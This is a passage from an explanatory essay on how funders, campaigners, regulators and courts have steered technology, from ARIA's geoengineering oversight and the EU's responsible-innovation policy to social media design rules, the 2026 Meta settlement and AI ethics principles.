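ARIA's rules look a lot like a longer version of the SPICE stage gate. ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* requires the effects of any outdoor experiment to disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and bans the release of toxic materials. Teams must involve local people in designing the experiment, and ARIA puts the experiment on hold if local support is insufficient. An independent committee then reviews the scientific value, the risks, the engagement and the wider consequences for society. SPICE's two baths of water would easily have met the physical requirements, but the team would still have had to do the work that the 2011 panel asked for.

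The agency also requires every funded team to sign a binding pledge to publish its experimental data and to let anyone use its patents for research without paying royalties. Such a pledge would have eased the patent dispute over SPICE, but it would not have fully satisfied people who want no private ownership, because teams can still hold patents and charge for commercial use.

Several people link the two episodes. Stilgoe sits on ARIA's committee. The committee's first chair, Piers Forster, led another geoengineering project from the same funding workshop as SPICE. Hunt is leading an ARIA project on particles for the stratosphere, according to the Centre for Climate Repair's *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*. This time a balloon will carry tiny samples of mineral dust to between 15 and 22 kilometres, expose them for up to a few weeks and bring them back, as SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*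 describes. None of the dust will be released, which is more cautious than spraying, but the design also suits the scientific aim of seeing how the materials age.

These rules can't be credited to SPICE alone. Other researchers had proposed principles for geoengineering before the test, and a later Harvard plan for a balloon experiment also met opposition and ended without a flight. But the resemblance is close enough to suggest that British funders learned something from what happened in 2011.

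Under ARIA's *Programme oversight and governance* (2025), the committee can refuse a plan the first time and require changes, but ARIA's leadership makes the final decision. ARIA publishes the committee's recommendations, and members may criticise the decision in public. In December 2025 ARIA (2025) announced that its chief executive had approved funding, with conditions, for a set of outdoor experiments. Unlike the SPICE gate, this one has let experiments through, which makes it more useful to researchers but leaves critics wondering how often it will block a plan.

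None of this binds a company that does not need public money. Stardust, a start-up developing reflective particles, has raised $75 million, roughly as much as the funding for the whole ARIA programme, and wants governments as customers, according to Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). SRM360's *Stardust* reports that the company appears to have done some outdoor tests but has not disclosed where or when they took place or what they involved.

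Geoengineering has become more respectable as a field. A few years ago, hundreds of researchers signed a call to end public funding for solar geoengineering research. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a summit on deliberately intervening in the climate, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) finds that states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic edge from these technologies, and that governance is lagging.

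Watson's worry about the lack of international rules therefore still applies. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three two-day simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other actors in a crisis over cooling the planet. None of the three groups could agree on a framework. The players mostly argued about sovereignty and strategic advantage, and often overlooked the scientists in the room. A funder's stage gate is one of the few controls on geoengineering that anyone has put into practice, though it was never meant to settle disputes between governments.

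### Social scientists in the laboratory

Most research never faces anything as public as the SPICE review. Erik Fisher, a scholar of science policy, wanted to see whether ordinary laboratory decisions could take account of wider concerns. Governments act "upstream" when they choose what to fund and "downstream" when they regulate products. Fisher called his approach midstream modulation because it deals with the many small choices researchers make in between.

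Fisher first tried it in the 2000s in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado, where he spent long periods with graduate students working on nanotechnology. In regular conversations, he had them describe what they had to decide, what they were taking into account, what else they could do and what might follow from each option. He did not tell them what to choose. He expected that talking through a routine choice would make them notice alternatives they had been ignoring.

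The students and Fisher reported that they discussed different catalysts for making carbon nanotubes, and that the laboratory paid more attention to safety and the disposal of materials. These changes affected how people worked, and some also helped the science.

A larger project followed in 2009. Ten doctoral students each spent about 12 weeks in each of two laboratories, usually one at home and one abroad. In total, they worked in about 20 laboratories across North America, Europe and Asia. They interviewed researchers at the beginning and end of each stay and met some of them weekly in between. In some studies, researchers who gave only the first and last interviews served as a rough comparison group. Fisher and colleagues reported that the conversations had led to new ideas for antennas and for making nanoparticles, as well as safer practices.

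In *What happens in the Lab* (2011), Daan Schuurbiers, who worked in two of the laboratories, reported two kinds of learning. In the first, researchers find better ways to reach their existing goals, for example by handling waste more safely. In the second, they question the goals and values behind the work. Schuurbiers thought the method would do more if universities and funders made changes at the same time. Steven Flipse and colleagues later tried the method in a biotechnology company, where researchers were sceptical at first and then began to treat social questions as part of the job.

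Nobody seems to have published a count of decisions changed across all the laboratories, so we don't know how often the method works. The laboratories volunteered, and the person who held the conversations usually also judged their effect. There was no random assignment, so a student who switched chemicals after a few weeks of discussion might have switched anyway.

The published changes are mostly small. A graduate student can replace a catalyst but can't decide that the laboratory should stop working on nanotubes, because the professor and the funder have already chosen the topic. Midstream modulation is cheap, though, and it does reach responsiveness, which many RRI activities never do. The small changes might become substantial together if conversations like these were a normal part of scientific training, but no funder has tried it on that scale.

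### How Horizon 2020 treated RRI

The European Commission had much more power to influence research, because its Horizon 2020 programme distributed nearly €80 billion between 2014 and 2020, and researchers pay close attention to what a funder of that size rewards. The Commission made RRI a "cross-cutting issue", meaning it was supposed to influence the whole programme, from quantum computing to health.

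A dedicated programme, Science with and for Society, had a budget of €462 million, or about 0.6% of the total. By a wider count, the Commission had put €1.88 billion, a little over 2% of the total, into more than 1,100 projects related to some dimension of RRI. The American genome project gave its ethics programme 3 to 5% of its budget, but the shares are hard to compare because the European figure includes areas such as gender equality and science education.

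The most thorough evaluation is *Improve alignment of research policy and societal values*, published in *Science* in 2020 by Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues. They examined whether RRI made it from policy documents into funded projects. They read the programme's documents in 19 areas of research, from overall strategy down to proposal templates, and then interviewed 257 people, including officials and researchers. Finally, they used software to search the stated objectives of all 13,644 projects then on record for 10 to 12 keywords associated with each of the six keys.

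RRI was present in high-level strategy, weaker in the calls that invited researchers to apply for funding, and largely absent from the criteria reviewers used to score proposals. Horizon 2020 reviewers scored a typical proposal on scientific excellence, expected impact and the quality of its plan. An applicant who devoted a page to public engagement could gain little from it and had one less page for the science.

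Many of the people Novitzky and colleagues interviewed used the term "responsible research and innovation" (RRI) without understanding it. Novitzky and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 3,100 researchers with Horizon 2020 grants, the vast majority of whom were not familiar with RRI. They point out that researchers can be responsible without knowing the term. Such researchers may still worry about safety or talk to patients, but the policy is unlikely to have prompted them to do so.

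Keyword counts are a crude measure. A project can change direction because of a conversation with farmers without mentioning it in its objectives, or copy the right words from the call without changing anything. The study also had no baseline from before Horizon 2020, so it cannot show how much had improved, although Novitzky and colleagues consider the progress "nontrivial, given the history of science". But their most damaging finding, about scoring criteria, does not depend on keywords.

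*Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020* (2022), by Raúl Tabarés and colleagues, examines the reasons using documents, interviews and case studies from the same research project. People did not know what RRI meant or how its keys fit together. Officials and universities gave them little support, and scientific excellence and economic competitiveness took priority when aims conflicted. Many researchers saw RRI as one more section of a form to fill in.

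Two of the keys, open access and ethics, did better because their rules were binding. Horizon 2020 required grant holders to make their publications freely available, and it reviewed the ethics of proposals involving human subjects, embryos or animals. Applicants had to comply whatever they thought of RRI. But the previous research programme already had ethics reviews and an open-access pilot, so these requirements were only partly due to RRI.

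### Measuring the keys

The Commission also paid for a project called MoRRI to monitor RRI across the member states from 2014 to 2018. It produced 36 indicators, including women's share of senior research posts, the proportion of papers that were free to read, and whether universities had ethics committees. The survey of 3,100 researchers was part of this project.

These figures let officials compare countries and follow trends, which had been difficult before. But they mostly describe how research institutions are run, so higher scores would not show whether European laboratories were making different things.

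An expert group led by the philosopher Roger Strand had tried to avoid this problem in 2015 by defining the keys more broadly and adding indicators for social justice and sustainability. Owen and colleagues think the measurements still tied RRI more closely to the keys. Officials relied on the keys because they needed something they could count.

### What its founders think

Before Horizon 2020 began, the Commission considered four options for RRI, from business as usual to a legally binding initiative. It chose the second mildest, which one observer called "improved business as usual". Owen and colleagues conclude that their original vision, in which society would help decide what innovation was for, had been "a bridge too far". Key supporters left or moved to other departments, and in 2015 a new commissioner, Carlos Moedas, arrived with a different priority, open science.

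They also acknowledge that RRI researchers in information technology often worked in "sister projects" next to the main research, which continued much as before. Such efforts had "not created a self-sustaining culture of RRI". Owen and colleagues suggest that one of RRI's most lasting achievements may be the community of researchers it brought together, which included scientists, engineers and social scientists.

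This is strong evidence that RRI did not redirect much European research, because it comes from people who spent a decade promoting it. Their explanation is easier to dispute. They mostly blame the Commission for reducing a large idea to a checklist, but they also admit that the early frameworks gave little practical guidance. A reviewer with thirty proposals to score can check for a data plan, but it is much less clear how they would score a new relationship between science and society. SPICE shows that the broader version could work when a funder set specific criteria and held back the money, but EPSRC did that for only one test in one project. Owen and colleagues describe the later adoption of responsible innovation in Britain as patchy too.

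Horizon Europe, which replaced Horizon 2020 in 2021, still mentions RRI among its objectives but gives it far less prominence, and Science with and for Society is no longer a separate programme. Some parts of RRI have gained force under other names. Reviewers now consider open science, including citizen involvement where relevant, when they score a proposal's excellence. Since 2022 universities and public research bodies have needed a gender equality plan to receive a grant, which is a stricter condition than RRI itself ever had.

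In July 2025 the Commission proposed €175 billion for the next programme, which will run from 2028 to 2034, and linked it closely to a new European Competitiveness Fund. The proposal does not seem to restore RRI to the place it had in 2014. It emphasizes excellent science and helping European companies catch up with American and Chinese ones, the same two aims that usually took priority over RRI when they conflicted with it in Horizon 2020.

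## 2013 to today: humane technology and social media

Social media companies fund their own products, so no research council could withhold money for a new feed as one did for the SPICE balloon. Reformers began by trying to persuade the engineers and executives who built social media.

In 2013 Tristan Harris, who had joined Google when it bought his start-up, made a slide presentation called "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention" and sent it to about ten colleagues. In a talk published by Stanford eCorner (2024), Harris recalls that 150 people were viewing the slides at once the next morning, and 450 later that day. Larry Page, who ran Google, heard about them in three meetings. Google let Harris work on design ethics, but its products changed little over the next few years.

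Harris left in 2016 to work on Time Well Spent, a non-profit campaign. Technology companies usually judged a product by how much time people spent on it, and the campaign wanted them to ask whether people thought that time was well spent. Harris's talk *An ethical attention economy* (2015) had already proposed a rating for apps, modelled partly on the organic movement. No such label caught on. Switching to a kinder social network is harder than switching to organic carrots, because a teenager who switches alone will find few friends there.

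In 2018 Harris founded the Center for Humane Technology with Randima Fernando and Aza Raskin, who had designed an early version of infinite scroll, a feed that never ends. In *What We Do*, the organisation describes its staff as "insiders working toward meaningful change" and says innovation needs higher standards, not a slower pace. It has since extended its work to AI.

### How advertising rewards designs that hold attention

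Most social networks are free to use and earn their money from advertising. Suppose an app has 100 million daily users and shows each one an advert every two minutes. If a new design keeps each user on the app for ten more minutes a day, the company can sell 500 million more adverts a day without gaining any new users.

The feed is a social media company's main tool for increasing use. Software estimates how likely a user is to click, like, comment on or keep watching each post, and puts the posts with the highest combined scores at the top. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use, while investors reward companies that deliver large audiences to advertisers. A designer will therefore struggle to win support for a change that lowers use this quarter, even if users would appreciate it in a year.

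In an interview with PBS, Harris compared the short wait before an app shows the number of new notifications to the spin of a slot machine, because people check more often when they can't predict the reward. He also thought competition made restraint difficult. If YouTube becomes less absorbing, its users may give the time to Facebook instead, so companies enter what he calls a "race to the bottom of the brain stem". In *An Arms Race for Your Attention*, Harris (2017) advised people who want to learn a company's real goals to ignore its mission statement and look at what it is beholden to.

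Clicks are also a poor guide to what people want. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that posts close to breaking the site's rules got more engagement "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He called this pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues disagree, because ranking posts by engagement also leads people to write posts of that kind.

The incentives are weaker than Harris's slogan suggests. Advertisers dislike appearing next to ugly material, and users who regret their time on an app may eventually delete it. But these effects take time to appear, while a team can measure extra minutes of use within days.

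### Facebook changes its feed

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would show people more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and publishers. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. At the end of the month, Facebook (2018) reported that it had already begun showing fewer viral videos "to make sure people's time is well spent", and that its changes had reduced use by roughly 50 million hours a day.

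The decline was about 5% of all the time people spent on Facebook, according to WGBH (2018), or about two minutes a day out of roughly 43 for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. The number of daily users increased slightly during the quarter, and the company's revenue for the year grew by nearly half. As Computerworld New Zealand noted, the decline came before Facebook changed its feed in January, so the new emphasis on friends and family can't have caused it.

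The later change to Facebook's feed turned out differently. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published details from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving the company. Facebook's new formula scored posts by what the company called meaningful social interactions. A like was worth one point, a reaction such as the angry face was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. People often write long comments when they are furious, so the formula could favor posts that made them angry.

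Facebook's own researchers warned that the formula had "unhealthy side effects" on political posts and news. Some European political parties told the company they had started posting more attacks on their opponents because attacks now reached more people. According to the same documents, besides improving users' well-being, executives wanted the change to reverse a decline in comments and posts in 2017. Staff later suggested ways to reduce the harm, but Zuckerberg resisted some of them for fear of lowering engagement.

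Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades and that a ranking change had not caused them. The documents don't disprove this, since the researchers mostly studied which posts spread and could not observe how politics would have gone under the old feed. But the company had adopted the movement's phrase and then built a feed that still rewarded engagement, with more weight on comments, which is a clear case of co-optation. The earlier cut in viral videos is a better example of steering, though a small one.

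### Screen-time tools and hidden likes

Google announced "digital wellbeing" tools for Android phones in May 2018, and Apple announced a similar feature, Screen Time, in June. Both show people how long they have used each app and let them set daily limits. *Google’s Vision doc for digital wellbeing (deck and transcript)*, a web page that hosts Harris's slides, describes the Android tools as the culmination of five years of work at Google that began with the slides. A Deutsche Telekom biography of Harris lists both companies' tools among the campaign's results.

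The dates and the vocabulary fit that claim, but others were asking for similar changes. In January 2018 two Apple shareholders, the investment fund Jana Partners and the pension fund for California's teachers, had published a letter urging the company to give parents more control over children's phones. Apple also had little to lose, because it earned most of its money from selling devices. Google had more at stake, since it owns YouTube.

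In 2019 Instagram, which belongs to Facebook's parent company, Meta, began a test that hid the number of likes on other people's posts, meant to reduce the pressure to compete. Newspaper reports on the leaked documents said the test had not measurably improved users' well-being, but that executives expected the press and parents to welcome the feature as a sign that Instagram cared. In 2021 Instagram gave users the option to hide like counts but left them visible by default.

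### What limits can do

The best evidence on self-set limits comes from *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and had them install an app that recorded their use. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

A randomly chosen group could use the app to set their own daily limits, and any change to a limit took effect only the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits. Over 12 weeks, they used the six services 22 minutes a day less than people without the feature, a reduction of 16%. People who were already using their phones exactly as much as they wanted would have had little reason to restrict themselves.

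The researchers also offered some participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over about three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the offer and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after it ended, which suggests that the original use was partly habit. Using a model based on these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the experiment took place in the first months of the pandemic, when routines were unusual.

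Even a short delay can help people use apps less. In a study published in 2023, Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen followed 280 users of one sec, an app that makes people wait a moment before opening another app they have chosen. They gave up on opening the app 36% of the time, and after six weeks they were trying to open those apps 37% less often. But the users had all looked for help with their phone habits, and the study had no comparison group for these figures.

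Tools that the platforms designed themselves have had much less effect. In March 2023 TikTok announced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, who could continue by entering a passcode. Kentucky's attorney general later sued the company, and faulty redactions let reporters read the complaint's quotations from internal documents about the feature. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that in TikTok's test, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The company measured the tool's success partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust. TikTok said the complaint used misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context.

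TikTok had also decided in advance how much use it was willing to lose. According to the lawsuit, as reported in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the company planned to revisit the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. *Measuring Risk*, a study by Chapman and Steinberg (2026) for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, found that an initial threshold for new screen-time tools was only 5%. A tool as effective as the economists' self-set limits would have reduced use by more than either threshold.

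Few people turn on optional tools. Chapman and Steinberg report that Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use its opt-in reminders to take a break. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that 77 to 91% of American TikTok users kept the default time reminders in the year to January 2025, but only 1.5% turned on screen-time breaks.

| Change | How people came to have it | Result |
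|---|---|---|
| Fewer viral videos on Facebook, 2017 | The company changed the feed | About 2 minutes less per user a day |
| TikTok's 60-minute limit for teenagers | On by default, with a passcode to continue | 1.5 minutes less a day |
| TikTok's screen-time breaks | Users had to turn them on | 1.5% of users did |
| Self-set limits, 2020 experiment | Volunteers installed an app | 22 minutes less a day |
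| $50 for each hour saved, same experiment | Researchers paid volunteers | 56 minutes less a day |

A default therefore reaches far more people than an option, but it has little effect if they can dismiss it in a few seconds. The adults in the experiment had volunteered and were probably more willing to cut down than the average teenager on TikTok, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 22 minutes and a minute and a half.

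### Short video after 2018

While phones were gaining timers, feeds became better at holding attention. TikTok merged with a rival app, Musical.ly, in August 2018 and reached a billion monthly users three years later. Its main feed shows short videos from strangers, one per swipe, and selects them using data on how long the person watched earlier ones. Instagram copied the format with Reels in 2020, and YouTube did so with Shorts. In 2023 Zuckerberg told investors that AI recommendations had increased time spent on Instagram by more than 24% since Reels launched.

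In 2018, Facebook promised fewer viral videos and more contact between friends, but nearly the reverse happened. In a 2025 antitrust case, Meta told an American court that people spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends.

If the movement aimed to change how companies design feeds, it had failed by the early 2020s. Facebook showed restraint until a competitor grew quickly without it, as Harris's account of competition predicts. But this also means that appeals to designers and executives were never likely to be enough.

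### Britain's code for children

Governments began by restricting what platforms could do to children. Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, came from an amendment that Beeban Kidron, a film-maker and member of the House of Lords, attached to the Data Protection Act of 2018. The code, which companies had to follow from September 2021, sets 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use. Privacy settings must be high by default, location tracking must normally be off, and companies may not use design tricks to get children to give up more data. The regulator can fine companies that break the data protection law underlying the code.

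In the months before the deadline, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for users under 18, TikTok stopped sending notifications to younger teenagers after 9 p.m., and Instagram made new accounts private by default for under-16s. Companies often made these changes in many countries at once, probably because one design for all children was simpler than a separate one for Britain.

In *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024), Steve Wood counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. The number peaked at 42 in 2021, the year the code took full effect. The companies seldom said that a law had prompted a change, so Wood relied partly on timing to link changes to regulation.

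Wood had reasons to find that the code worked. He had been Britain's deputy information commissioner while the regulator was writing it, and 5Rights, the charity Kidron founded, helped run the research centre that published the study. In his count, he gave a new page of advice to parents the same weight as private accounts for millions of teenagers. He also criticised companies for relying on parental controls that few families use. But the cluster of changes in 2021 is hard to explain without the code, since TikTok was growing quickly and had no commercial reason to send teenagers fewer notifications.

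California passed a law modelled on the code in 2022, but a federal court blocked it the following year on free-speech grounds.

### Australia's age limit

Australia went further and, from 10 December 2025, required large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. For that age group, the law is closer to a refusal campaign than to humane design, because it tries to keep children off the feed rather than change it. The regulator, eSafety, soon announced the scale of the platforms' response in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. Australia has far fewer than 4.7 million children aged 10 to 15, so this figure must include many spare or unused accounts.

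eSafety's survey report *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives a better idea of the law's effect. It compared answers from more than 4,000 parents and children before the law began with answers from about 1,000 of them three months after. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

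Most children who kept their accounts had not needed to cheat. Half said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. About 37% had given their age as 16 or over. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being or offline activities. One unintended effect was that the share of parents who did not know their child had recently used social media rose from 23% to 33%.

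The law may work better with time. Children became less likely to agree that those without social media were missing out (43% before, 36% after), and a shared rule may help parents who worry about isolating their child. But the survey had no comparison group in another country, so it can't separate the law's effect from other trends. In March the regulator moved towards enforcement against five platforms (eSafety, *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*). FBC News reported that the government planned to double the maximum penalty and give the regulator stronger powers to demand evidence.

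### European rules on addictive design

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It also makes them offer users a feed that isn't based on profiling them, and bans adverts targeted at children using their personal data. That ban restricts how platforms make money from advertising, but they can still sell other adverts to show during the extra time a child spends on them.

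The Commission's clearest success so far involved TikTok Lite, a version of the app that in 2024 paid users in France and Spain small rewards for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened an investigation in April, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. The programme was new and few people depended on it, so TikTok could give it up easily.

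In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that the addictive design of TikTok's main app breaks the Digital Services Act. According to EMARKETER's *EU regulators target TikTok’s ‘addictive’ design, threatening changes to core engagement features*, the Commission could make TikTok disable infinite scroll or fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Disabling infinite scroll would be a much larger change than anything TikTok has offered voluntarily.

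### The American trials of 2026

In the United States, the pressure came from courts. American law largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, so lawyers for children and states argued instead that the apps' design was defective or that companies had deceived the public about that design. Snap and TikTok settled the first Los Angeles case just before trial.

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found against Meta, and the next day a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who had used their products since childhood (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles award was only $6 million, but thousands of similar claims were pending. A judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July. Meta is also challenging the New Mexico judgments, which total more than $900 million (Fortune, 2026).

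A federal trial brought by state attorneys general opened in Oakland in August. Meta settled within ten days, without admitting wrongdoing. Together with a separate agreement with Texas, the settlement could cost it about $18 billion over ten years, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the main changes for under-18s on Facebook and Instagram in the participating states:

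- A combined limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- No access to feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. by default
- No notifications during school hours, apart from direct messages and security or safety alerts
- Hidden like counts by default
- Options to turn off autoplay and use a feed without personal recommendations

Many of these ideas were on Time Well Spent's list years earlier. The settlement goes further than TikTok's passcode because a teenager cannot dismiss the limit alone. But an average user may not notice it. A teenager who spent 107 minutes a day on Meta's apps, as TikTok found for its own app, would not reach the two-hour limit. The limit will mainly affect heavy users, whom people worry about most.

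Meta's settlement leaves the personalised feed on by default. The Knight-Georgetown Institute complains in *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* that Meta need only remind teenagers four times a year that they can choose a chronological feed. Europeans have had a similar choice for years, with no measurable evidence that it made young people more satisfied. The settlement's time limits last five years, or up to ten if rivals accept stricter ones. Jennifer King, a Stanford data policy specialist, points out that the agreement does not deal with infinite scroll (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

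An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. Live Science's *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough* objects that Meta can keep information it considers confidential out of the public reports, and that the auditor's job could end after five years. New Mexico's attorney general thinks the state won stronger protections at trial. An article in Lawfare argues that the settlement goes too far, because states should not use settlements to obtain what the constitution forbids them to legislate. A federal appeals court had already blocked a California rule on like counts.

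About $5 billion of the money depends on whether Meta's competitors accept similar duties. If they do, Meta must also tighten its own limits. Meta has an interest in restricting TikTok and YouTube, but the clause also addresses the problem Harris described, that a company acting alone loses users to its competitors. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, agreed with the company that voluntary action by one firm was not enough, but wondered "why it took a courtroom to get Meta there".

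Jury selection for another Los Angeles case, against Meta and Snap, began on 28 October, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*.

### Who deserves the credit?

The movement can most plausibly take credit for the changes of 2018. Zuckerberg used its slogan, its founder, Harris, had worked at Google, and the first screen-time tools did much of what he had asked for. But these changes were also the weakest. The changes that teenagers can't easily switch off came later, from people with legal power.

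Parents and child-safety groups did much of the work that led to them. Kidron was campaigning for children's rights online around the time Harris was writing his slides. In Britain, Ian Russell campaigned for years after the suicide of his daughter Molly, and in 2022 a coroner concluded that harmful online material had contributed to her death. American families brought many of the lawsuits. Children and Screens, a research institute, credits the state attorneys general and years of effort by parents for the Meta settlement, and does not single out the technologists' movement.

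Whistleblowers supplied evidence that outsiders could not have obtained. Haugen's documents helped set off the state investigations of Meta. Arturo Béjar, who had led child-safety work at the company, testified in the Oakland trial just before the settlement. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, told Bansal and Hendrix that the evidence emerging in court and a bill pending in California had pushed Zuckerberg to settle.

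The movement probably helped these campaigns in two ways. It made people familiar with the idea that an app's design could be harmful whatever its users posted, especially through *The Social Dilemma*, a popular 2020 Netflix documentary with Harris as its central figure. That idea became essential in court, but lawyers had their own reasons to develop it, since the law protected companies from most claims about content. In 2021 an appeals court allowed a case against Snapchat to proceed over a filter that displayed a user's speed. The movement also made it more respectable for technology workers to criticise their employers, although nobody has shown that Haugen or Béjar would otherwise have kept quiet.

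The campaigns overlapped, so it is hard to divide the credit exactly. Common Sense Media partnered with the Center for Humane Technology from the Center's first weeks. The movement's ideas had reached Congress by 2019, when Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban infinite scroll and autoplay and limit use to 30 minutes a day by default. The bill never came to a vote. The ideas affected Meta only when states could threaten it with enormous damages.

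Without Harris, a children's code and lawsuits would almost certainly still have come, because parents were alarmed and the companies' own research was damaging. The lawsuits might have focused more on predators and harmful posts, and less on autoplay and notifications. This difference in focus is a modest effect on where the technology went, and it reaches children far more than adults, whose feeds no one has restricted in a comparable way.

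### Two lines of criticism

The historian Lee Vinsel argued in a 2021 essay that critics often repeat the technology industry's claims about itself but present them as threats instead of promises, a habit he called "criti-hype". Facebook tells advertisers that it can predict and influence what people do. *The Social Dilemma* makes much the same claim to viewers, and shows actors inside a computer steering a teenage boy. If the companies exaggerate, so do critics who repeat their claims, and this makes the companies look more powerful and the critics' own expertise look more valuable.

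Vinsel has a point. In its lawsuit, Kentucky cited an internal TikTok finding that people form a habit after 260 videos. It assumed that each video lasted eight seconds, which is about as short as they get, and concluded that an average user was likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes. But forming a habit is not the same as becoming addicted. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. An average can hide serious harm to a minority, but this one does not fit the idea that the technology controls a generation.

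The movement would have a stronger case, however, if it dropped the idea of mind control and claimed only smaller harms, such as lost sleep or half an hour of unwanted scrolling a day. These harms add up across a billion people. Allcott and colleagues found that ordinary adults wanted to use social media less, and did so when they had a tool that enforced their limits.

In their 2018 *Guardian* essay "Why Silicon Valley can't fix itself", Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel argued that "tech humanists" such as Harris treated the problem as bad design that better designers could correct, and so left the same few companies in charge. Facebook could profit from the reform, because a shorter visit in which people comment and talk to friends may produce more valuable data than an hour of idly watching videos. Zuckerberg had told investors that the focus on meaningful connections would strengthen the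 business. Tarnoff and Weigel wanted the public to have power over what companies build and who owns it.

They wrote this three years before the leaked documents came out, and what happened to Facebook's feed fits their argument well. The movement replies that it has always been concerned with more than screens and buttons. Harris was talking in 2017 about what companies are beholden to, and the Center for Humane Technology says it now uses legislation and lawsuits to change those incentives. It does not propose to take the companies away from their shareholders. If it did, it would lose some of its access to executives, which is one of the things it advertises.

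So far the law has changed some of the rules for platforms, but not who owns them or their advertising model. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, complains that the Meta settlement changes product features but leaves the underlying business model alone. New York has come closer to regulating that model. A 2024 state law bars platforms from giving minors an addictive personalised feed without a parent's consent, and the state has now issued final rules for it, according to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Platform Design in Policy and Industry*. If the rules survive in court, they will test whether regulators can remove the most profitable design for one group of users while companies keep selling advertising aimed at everyone else.

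## 2016–2022 and after: ethics principles at AI companies

Some of the companies that ran social networks were also leading developers of AI, and they began publishing ethical principles for it well before any law required them to. In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, which brings companies together with universities and campaign groups to agree on good practice. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, gathered AI researchers at Asilomar, where biologists had debated gene splicing in 1975. The institute published 23 principles, which thousands of people signed. In 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts to write guidelines for trustworthy AI.

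The biologists' rules worked because a funder made them a condition of its grants, but nobody who signed the 2017 principles stood to lose money by breaking them. The Partnership on AI had a similar weakness. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change how member companies behaved.

### What 84 documents had in common

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 sets of principles and guidelines, 88% of them published after 2016. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain together produced more than a third, and no African or South American country had issued its own.

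Five principles appeared in more than half of the 84 documents: transparency (73), fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Only 14 mentioned sustainability and 6 mentioned solidarity.

The agreement was partly just in wording. Some groups used "transparency" to mean that developers should disclose their source code, while others meant disclosing a system's limitations or the fact that developers were using AI at all. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from companies. A company that relies on its own technical tools is still judging itself, whereas an audit can let an outsider find fault.

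### Do codes and workshops change decisions?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted one of computing's oldest ethics codes in 1972. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code's effect on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer and decided what to do in 11 cases, many based on dilemmas programmers had described online. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

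The researchers found no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 cases between people who had seen the code of ethics and people who had not, whether they were students or professionals. One case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars cheated emissions tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 (43%) were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not (38%).

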